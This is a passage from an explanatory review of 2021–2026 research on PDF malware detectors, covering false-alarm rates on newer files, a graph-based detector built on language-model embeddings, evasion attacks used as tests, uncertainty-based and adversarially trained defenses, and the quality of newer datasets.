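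In 2025, Liu and colleagues attacked the published A+B+E network again. Their gradient attack on feature vectors reduced its detection rate to 0%, the same result as in 2020. A genetic search on feature vectors, limited to 1,000 queries, left it at 81%. In a reverse mimicry attack using real files, the network detected just over half of them, close to the earlier result. None of these attacks relocated the exploit within a malicious file, so they don't show whether a better version of the combined attack could evade the network with the remaining 44%.

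## 2021–2026: re-tests on newer files and graph-based detectors

Almost all the results so far come from Contagio, whose files date from 2013 or earlier. In 2025, Liu and colleagues ran two of the hardened detectors on 45,000 other PDFs. Both still detected about 97% of the malware, but one flagged an eighth of the benign files and the other a quarter. They also introduced a detector that represents a PDF as a graph of linked objects. It raised fewer false alarms and caught every file in a reverse-mimicry attack, although its language model had processed the newer test files during pretraining.

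### Two older defenses on new files

The two detectors were Chen and colleagues' A+B+E network, which had verified training, and a version of Hidost that Tong and colleagues had retrained with conserved features fixed. Liu and colleagues used the model files that the original researchers had released, without retraining them, so both detectors were trained only on Contagio.

The new test set has 21,000 malicious files from CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022 and 24,000 benign files from the internet, including bills, books and interactive forms. Liu and colleagues compared checksums to make sure that none of them were also in Contagio, and used timestamps to confirm that the files were newer.

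| Detector | False positive rate, Contagio | False positive rate, newer files | Detection rate, Contagio | Detection rate, newer files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+E network | 1.89% | 25.28% | 99.97% | 97.04% |
| Hidost, conserved features fixed | 4.96% | 12.59% | 99.75% | 97.31% |

Tong and colleagues had reported only the AUC for Hidost on Contagio. Liu and colleagues reproduced that AUC almost exactly (0.9984) and also found that the model flagged 4.96% of benign files.

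On the mail server from the first section, with 99,700 benign and 300 malicious files, a false positive rate of 25.28% would mean about 25,200 false alarms. Only 1.1% of alarms would be real, compared with 14% at the rate measured on Contagio. For Hidost, the share would be 2.3%, and with so few real alarms, no operator could use either detector in this form.

### Why the false alarms increased

Liu and colleagues argue for two explanations: both defenses put too much weight on catching evasive malware and too little on recognizing benign files, and benign PDFs have changed faster than malicious ones since Contagio appeared.

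Their own results suggest that the age of the training data matters a great deal. They also trained several graph-based detectors on Contagio, without any training against evasion. For the detectors whose language models had not processed the newer files, false positive rates rose from 0.01–2.26% on Contagio to 3.6–24.4% on the newer files. The worst did almost as badly as the A+B+E network. So a detector can start to flag many more benign files even if it was never hardened.

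Liu and colleagues did not test an ordinary Hidost network on the newer files, so their results don't show how much of the increase comes from the defenses. Training for property E could plausibly make the problem worse, since it teaches the network that benign content doesn't make a file harmless. Hidost's fixed list of paths may also contribute, because the detector ignores paths that did not occur in Contagio. If newer software writes such paths, a harmless form with a script may look more like malware.

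Some of the benign test files were also unusual. Liu and colleagues cite the PDF Association's *Stressful PDF Corpus* as one source. It contains 32,679 files attached to bug reports for 32 PDF technologies, such as Ghostscript and LibreOffice, and many are there because they caused problems for a parser. The PDF Association warns on the download page that the corpus may contain malicious files, so some of the apparent false alarms could be correct detections. Liu and colleagues do not break down the 24,000 benign files by source, but most must have come from outside the government collection they also cite, which has only 1,000 files.

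The drop in detection rates was probably smaller because the malware was more familiar. A checksum identifies only exact copies, so the newer set could still contain close variants of Contagio's malware.

Chen and colleagues had measured differences of one or two percentage points between their networks, but changing the test files raised one network's false positive rate by more than 23 points. The Contagio figures are therefore still useful for comparing defenses on the same files, but not for predicting the number of false alarms today. The 25.28% rate is also a poor forecast, because it describes an old model on a partly unusual collection. Retraining the same network with recent benign files might reduce the rate considerably, as Smutz and Stavrou's experiment with local files did for PDFrate. Liu and colleagues also did not test the A+B network, which had raised fewer false alarms on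 Contagio than the A+B+E network.

### From a PDF object to a graph

Liu and colleagues argue that retraining cannot fully fix a detector whose features are too simple. Their alternative adapts a method from program analysis, which often represents a program as a graph of instruction blocks connected by jumps. In their version for PDFs, each object is a block and each reference is a jump.

The first step is to read the file with their parser, Poir, which searches the whole body for objects, so a damaged cross-reference table does not stop it. Poir closes unterminated strings and arrays, calculates missing stream lengths, and adds an empty object where a reference leads nowhere. Unlike the six common parsers, it finished reading every file in the test, but it may not repair a damaged file the same way the victim's PDF reader does.

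Poir then rewrites each object in a simple language that resembles assembly code. Every line has an index (the object's number and version), an attribute, a type and a value. The table shows the result for the root of the first section's example file. The root starts a script stored in object 4. In a PDF, "4 0 R" is a reference to version 0 of object 4.

| Entry in the file | Index | Attribute | Type | Value | Word for the language model |
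|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| /Type /Catalog | 1-0 | /Type | name | /Catalog | Type_name |
| /Pages 2 0 R | 1-0 | /Pages | ref | 2-0 | Pages_ref |
| /OpenAction (a dictionary) | 1-0 | /OpenAction | dict | blank | OpenAction_dict |
| /S /JavaScript, inside it | 1-0 | /OpenAction/S | name | /JavaScript | OpenAction/S_name |
| /JS 4 0 R, inside it | 1-0 | /OpenAction/JS | ref | 4-0 | OpenAction/JS_ref |

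The last column joins the attribute and the type into one word and leaves out the index and the value. Object 1 becomes a "sentence" of five words. Leaving out the values keeps the vocabulary manageable, but it also removes the script itself from the language model's input. The model can learn that a file starts a script when opened and keeps it in a separate object, but not what the script does.

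The next step turns each sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. The best version of the detector uses BERT, a type of language model that reads the words on both sides of a gap. Liu and colleagues pretrained it on PDF objects with two tasks that need no labels. In the first, the model predicts hidden words, for example OpenAction/JS_ref from the other four words in the sentence. In the second, it receives two objects and predicts whether one refers to the other, as is the case for objects 1 and 4 in the example.

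Finally, the vectors become the nodes of a graph, and the references become its links. Object 1 has links to the page list (object 2) and the script (object 4), and the page list has a link to the page (object 3). A graph isomorphism network, a type of neural network designed to tell graphs with different structures apart, updates each node's vector with

h_v′ = MLP((1 + ε) · h_v + Σ h_u)

Here h_v is the node's current vector, and the sum covers the vectors h_u of its neighbors. ε is a learned number that sets the weight of h_v, and MLP is a small neural network. The detector has two such layers, so information can travel along two references. It then combines the nodes into a description of the whole file and classifies the file as malicious or benign.

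Unlike Hidost, this detector does not need a fixed list of structural paths. A payload in an unusual place still has its own node, and the neighboring nodes show how the file uses it.

### Accuracy on old and new files

Liu and colleagues trained the graph classifiers on 70% of Contagio and tested them on the other 30% and on the newer files. They compared several language models. BERT-20k was trained on the roughly 20,000 Contagio files, and BERT-65k on those plus all 45,000 newer files. The others included text-embedding-3, a general-purpose OpenAI model that runs only on the company's servers.

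| Language model | Accuracy, Contagio | False positive rate, Contagio | Accuracy, newer files | False positive rate, newer files | Detection rate, newer files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-20k | 99.90% | 0.11% | 94.40% | 8.60% | 97.82% |
| BERT-65k | 99.93% | 0.07% | 96.62% | 4.77% | 98.14% |
| text-embedding-3 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 97.31% | 3.58% | 98.33% |

In their abstract, Liu and colleagues highlight a false positive rate of 0.07%. They also describe their method as minimally affected by changes in PDFs over time, but on the newer files the rate was 4.77%, 68 times as high. At that rate, the mail server would get about 4,760 false alarms, and 5.8% of all alarms would be real. The older defenses did much worse on the same files, but this is still far too many false alarms for a detector that blocks files by itself.

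### Four attacks

Liu and colleagues tested the graph detectors against four attacks. Only the last one produced PDFs.

| Attack | What it changes | What the attacker can use | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | links in the graph | the model's gradients | 1,000 changes |
| Genetic | links and nodes in the graph | the score | 1,000 queries, in 10 generations of 100 variants |
| Random noise | vectors of the objects with the most links | the label | 1,000 queries |
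| Reverse mimicry | real benign files, which receive a payload | nothing | 500 starting files |

For the older defenses, they wrote versions of the gradient and genetic attacks that switch Hidost's yes/no features on or off. They left out random noise, because it would produce values other than 0 and 1. The next table shows the share of attacked samples that each detector still caught.

| Detector | Gradient | Genetic | Random noise | Reverse mimicry |
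|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-65k | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| BERT-20k | at most 93% | over 98% | 99.9% | 42% |
| text-embedding-3 | 93% | 99% | much lower | 32% |
| Hidost, conserved features fixed | 94% | 71% | not tested | over 50% |
| A+B+E network | 0% | 81% | not tested | over 50% |

The first two columns do not compare the detectors fairly. The attack on Hidost's features can delete the path to the script, which is often the strongest evidence of malware. The gradient attack on the graph can only add or remove links, so the object that starts the script keeps its full description. An attacker with a real file could change both the objects and the links.

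The random noise attack is even less realistic, because it adds small random numbers to the vectors the language model produces, which no one can do by editing a PDF. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three attacks on graphs and vectors are unrealistic and present them as stress tests of the model.

The reverse mimicry result is therefore the most important. Liu and colleagues checked in the Cuckoo sandbox that their files still contacted the network as expected, and BERT-65k detected all of them. Their figure for Hidost is much lower than the 97% that Tong and colleagues had reported for a structure-based detector with conserved features. Liu and colleagues made their own attack files, so differences in the payloads or host documents may explain the gap.

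The paper's description of this experiment is inconsistent. According to one sentence, all three language models pretrained on 65,000 files detected the evasive samples. According to the next, the detection rate was 100% for BERT-65k and less than 20% for the "other models". The second sentence fits the rest of the paper better, at least for the models pretrained on 65,000 files, since a later table lists 15% for one of them, PV-DM. It can't apply to all the models, because the same table lists 42% for BERT-20k and 32% for text-embedding-3. Among the graph detectors, only BERT-65k caught more than half of the evasive samples.

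None of the four attacks was an adaptive attack on real files. Reverse mimicry dates from 2013 and uses no feedback from the detector. EvadeML would have been an obvious further test. In 2020, the A+B+E network held up best against a similar search until Chen and colleagues adapted the search to the defense, after which more than half of the files evaded the network. The graph detector has not undergone a comparable test.

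The detector's design may have weaknesses. Liu and colleagues observe that malicious scripts tend to be in a separate stream, while simple harmless ones are often written directly into the object that starts them. This difference helps the classifier, but PDF allows both forms, so malware may not need a separate stream. The detector also keeps disguised spellings of names as separate words instead of decoding them, so it can learn the spellings in its pretraining text but won't have learned new ones.

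### Pretraining on the test files

BERT-65k's pretraining text included all the newer files on which the researchers later tested it. The language model had therefore already been trained on the words and typical object structures of the test files, which would not be possible with future documents. Its vocabulary had 32,347 words, compared with 5,554 for the models that used only Contagio. Pretraining did not reveal which files were malicious, because it uses no labels, and the graph classifier was trained only on Contagio.

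BERT-20k shows how the same design performs without this advantage. Its false positive rate on the newer files was 8.60% instead of 4.77%, and it detected 42% of the reverse-mimicry files instead of 100%. (Its pretraining text did include Contagio's test files, so even its 0.11% on Contagio may be slightly too low.)

The comparison does not separate the effect of pretraining on the test files from the effect of pretraining on more text. A model pretrained on 45,000 unrelated recent PDFs might have done as well as BERT-65k. An operator could legitimately pretrain a model on unlabelled files from their own traffic, but the published result measures only how well the detector handles files that were available during pretraining. BERT-20k's figures are a safer estimate of performance on later files.

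### Which parts of the detector matter

To test what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues removed the object language from some versions and the graph from others. In place of the object language, they gave the language model each object's raw text. When they removed the graph, they gave an ordinary neural network the average of all the object vectors in a file.

| Version | Accuracy, Contagio | Accuracy, newer files | False positive rate, newer files | Reverse mimicry, before and after removal |
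|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-20k, raw text | 99.48% | 92.33% | 11.07% | 42% → 0% |
| BERT-20k, no graph | 99.80% | 89.85% | 17.72% | 42% → 0% |
| BERT-65k, no graph | 99.92% | 96.10% | 5.64% | 100% → 0% |
| text-embedding-3, no graph | 99.82% | 89.75% | 16.71% | 32% → 0% |

Removing the graph from BERT-65k made little difference on ordinary files, but detection under reverse mimicry fell from 100% to zero. The drop makes sense because averaging a few malicious objects with hundreds of benign ones gives nearly the same result as averaging the benign ones alone. The graph network processes each object with its neighbors before combining them all, so a small group of suspicious objects can have more influence.

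The complete reversal may also mean that the attack files have much in common. If many of them store the payload in a similar way, a detector will tend to catch or miss them together. Testing a wider variety of payloads would show whether the 100% result depends on a few such patterns.

The graph did not help every detector on ordinary files. PV-DM, pretrained on 65,000 files, was 91.71% accurate on the newer files with the graph and 92.84% accurate without it. Removing the graph still reduced its detection under reverse mimicry from 15% to zero.

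### Measuring uncertainty with Bayesian networks

In *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) returned to the idea behind mutual agreement analysis. They assume that evasive files lie in regions with little training data, so networks that agree on ordinary files will disagree there. A Bayesian neural network estimates a distribution over possible sets of weights rather than a single set. The researchers approximate this distribution with ten networks or ten random versions of one network.

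They measure disagreement by the mutual information

MI = H(average of the p_i) − average of the H(p_i)

Here p_i is the probability of malware that network i gives, and H is the entropy in bits, which is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 for a probability of 50%. If five networks give a file a probability of 99% and the other five give it 1%, the average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1. Each prediction has an entropy of only 0.08, so MI is 0.92. If all ten networks give 50%, the average is the same, but MI is 0 because the networks agree.

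For PDFs, the researchers used the Contagio collection and the unrestricted gradient attack of Chen and colleagues. The table gives the AUC for using uncertainty to separate evasive malware from benign files, where 50% is no better than guessing. Disagreement between networks can't be measured for the single network, so its uncertainty score is the entropy of its prediction.

| Method | Attack budget 7 | Attack budget 8 |
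|---|---|---|
| Single network | 59.43% | 65.32% |
| Ten networks, trained separately | 73.68% | 76.23% |
| Ten networks, pushed apart in training | 82.12% | 92.64% |

The best method, Stein variational gradient descent, trains the networks together and penalizes them for having similar weights. The results support the view that an ensemble needs diverse members, as Smutz and Stavrou's experiments with feature bagging also suggested. However, an AUC of 82% means that when one benign and one evasive file are picked at random, the benign file looks more suspicious almost one time in five. At a threshold that flags few benign files, the method might miss most of the evasive ones.

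The attack also operated on feature vectors, and Doan and colleagues did not build PDFs from them. They also do not describe a PDF version of the attack that tries to keep the uncertainty low, which would be the natural adaptive attack. They report the loss of ordinary accuracy only for Android apps, so their claim that the defense is "free" has little support for PDFs. They say they do not consider uncertainty alone a strong defense.

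### Training on known evasive files

*Leveraging Adversarial Samples for Enhanced Classification of Malicious and Evasive PDF Files* (2023) proposes training on evasive files from earlier studies, including files made with EvadeML, mimicry and reverse mimicry. One of its three systems adds these files to the training data. Another first decides whether a file is evasive and then passes it to one of two specialized detectors. The third predicts at once whether a file is malicious and whether it is evasive. The paper rejects uncertainty as a warning sign because a strong attack can produce a wrong answer with high confidence.

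All three new systems reached an F1 score of about 95% on an evasive test set, while a detector trained without evasive data reached 15.32%. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real. On more than 100,000 files from a university network, the new systems and the original detector all scored 95%, so the additional training does not seem to have hurt performance much on ordinary traffic.

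But the evasive test set consisted of 500,000 rows of feature values, not PDFs, which a generative model produced to resemble evasive data. The experiment has the same weakness as the 2012 vaccination tests, because the test data resembled the training data, and no attacker tried to evade the retrained systems.

### Guarantees from randomized smoothing

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers Windows programs, but it also describes CertRob, a 2024 detector by Gao and colleagues that gives guarantees for PDFs. CertRob uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a feature vector and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a limited change to the original vector cannot overturn it. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, randomized smoothing does not need interval analysis to give a guarantee,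 and it works with many types of classifier.

According to Giri and colleagues, CertRob restricts the random changes to certain features and sets priorities using Shapley values, which estimate each feature's contribution to a prediction. This may address a problem with using ordinary smoothing on PDFs. Ordinary smoothing's guarantees normally depend on how many features change or by how much, and inserting pages can change hundreds of features at once.

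### Are the newer datasets better?

The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity built CIC-Evasive-PDFMal2022 to correct the duplicates and the bias toward JavaScript that it had found in Contagio, but the dataset still depends heavily on that older collection. The institute took all 9,109 of its benign files from Contagio, along with 11,173 malicious ones, and added another 20,000 malicious files from VirusTotal. A detector trained on this dataset would therefore learn nothing about newer benign documents.

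The word "evasive" in its name is also misleading, because nobody had altered the files to evade a detector. *PDF Malware Detection based on Stacking Learning*, the 2022 paper by Issakhani, Victor and colleagues, introduced the dataset as a collection of files that are unusual for their class. The researchers removed duplicates, used the K-means algorithm to divide the files into two groups by feature similarity, and kept the 5,557 malicious and 4,468 benign files that landed in the group dominated by the other label. They then combined several classifiers and reached an accuracy of 98.69% on the dataset, which shows good performance on unusual files but not resistance to an attacker.

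In 2023, Liu, Joyce and colleagues compared both collections with malware from VirusTotal and benign files from government websites. They found marked differences and published a larger dataset, PdfRep, with 170,479 benign and 322,759 malicious samples. According to Alani and Damiani, PdfRep has only 15 features per file and does not capture the structure of the PDFs. Its feature table therefore can't be used to retrain a detector like Hidost, which needs structural paths from the original files.

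Alani and Damiani collected 13,235 usable benign files with a web crawler and 11,102 malicious ones from VirusTotal. They limited the benign files to sizes between 25 kB and 1.5 MB so that size alone would not reveal the label. Their best classifier had an F1 score above 0.99 on this set. Like the first results on Contagio, that score measures performance on ordinary files, not robustness.

Newer malware may also require different defenses. Alani and Damiani cite a 2025 Kaspersky report on PDFs that collect private information through forms, send users to malicious websites through fake CAPTCHAs, or show a still image that looks like a video. Such files can do harm without exploiting a bug in the PDF reader, and some may not need a script. Most of the conserved features that Tong and colleagues found in Contagio lead to scripts, so a defense based on them would offer little protection against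 a document whose only malicious part is a link.
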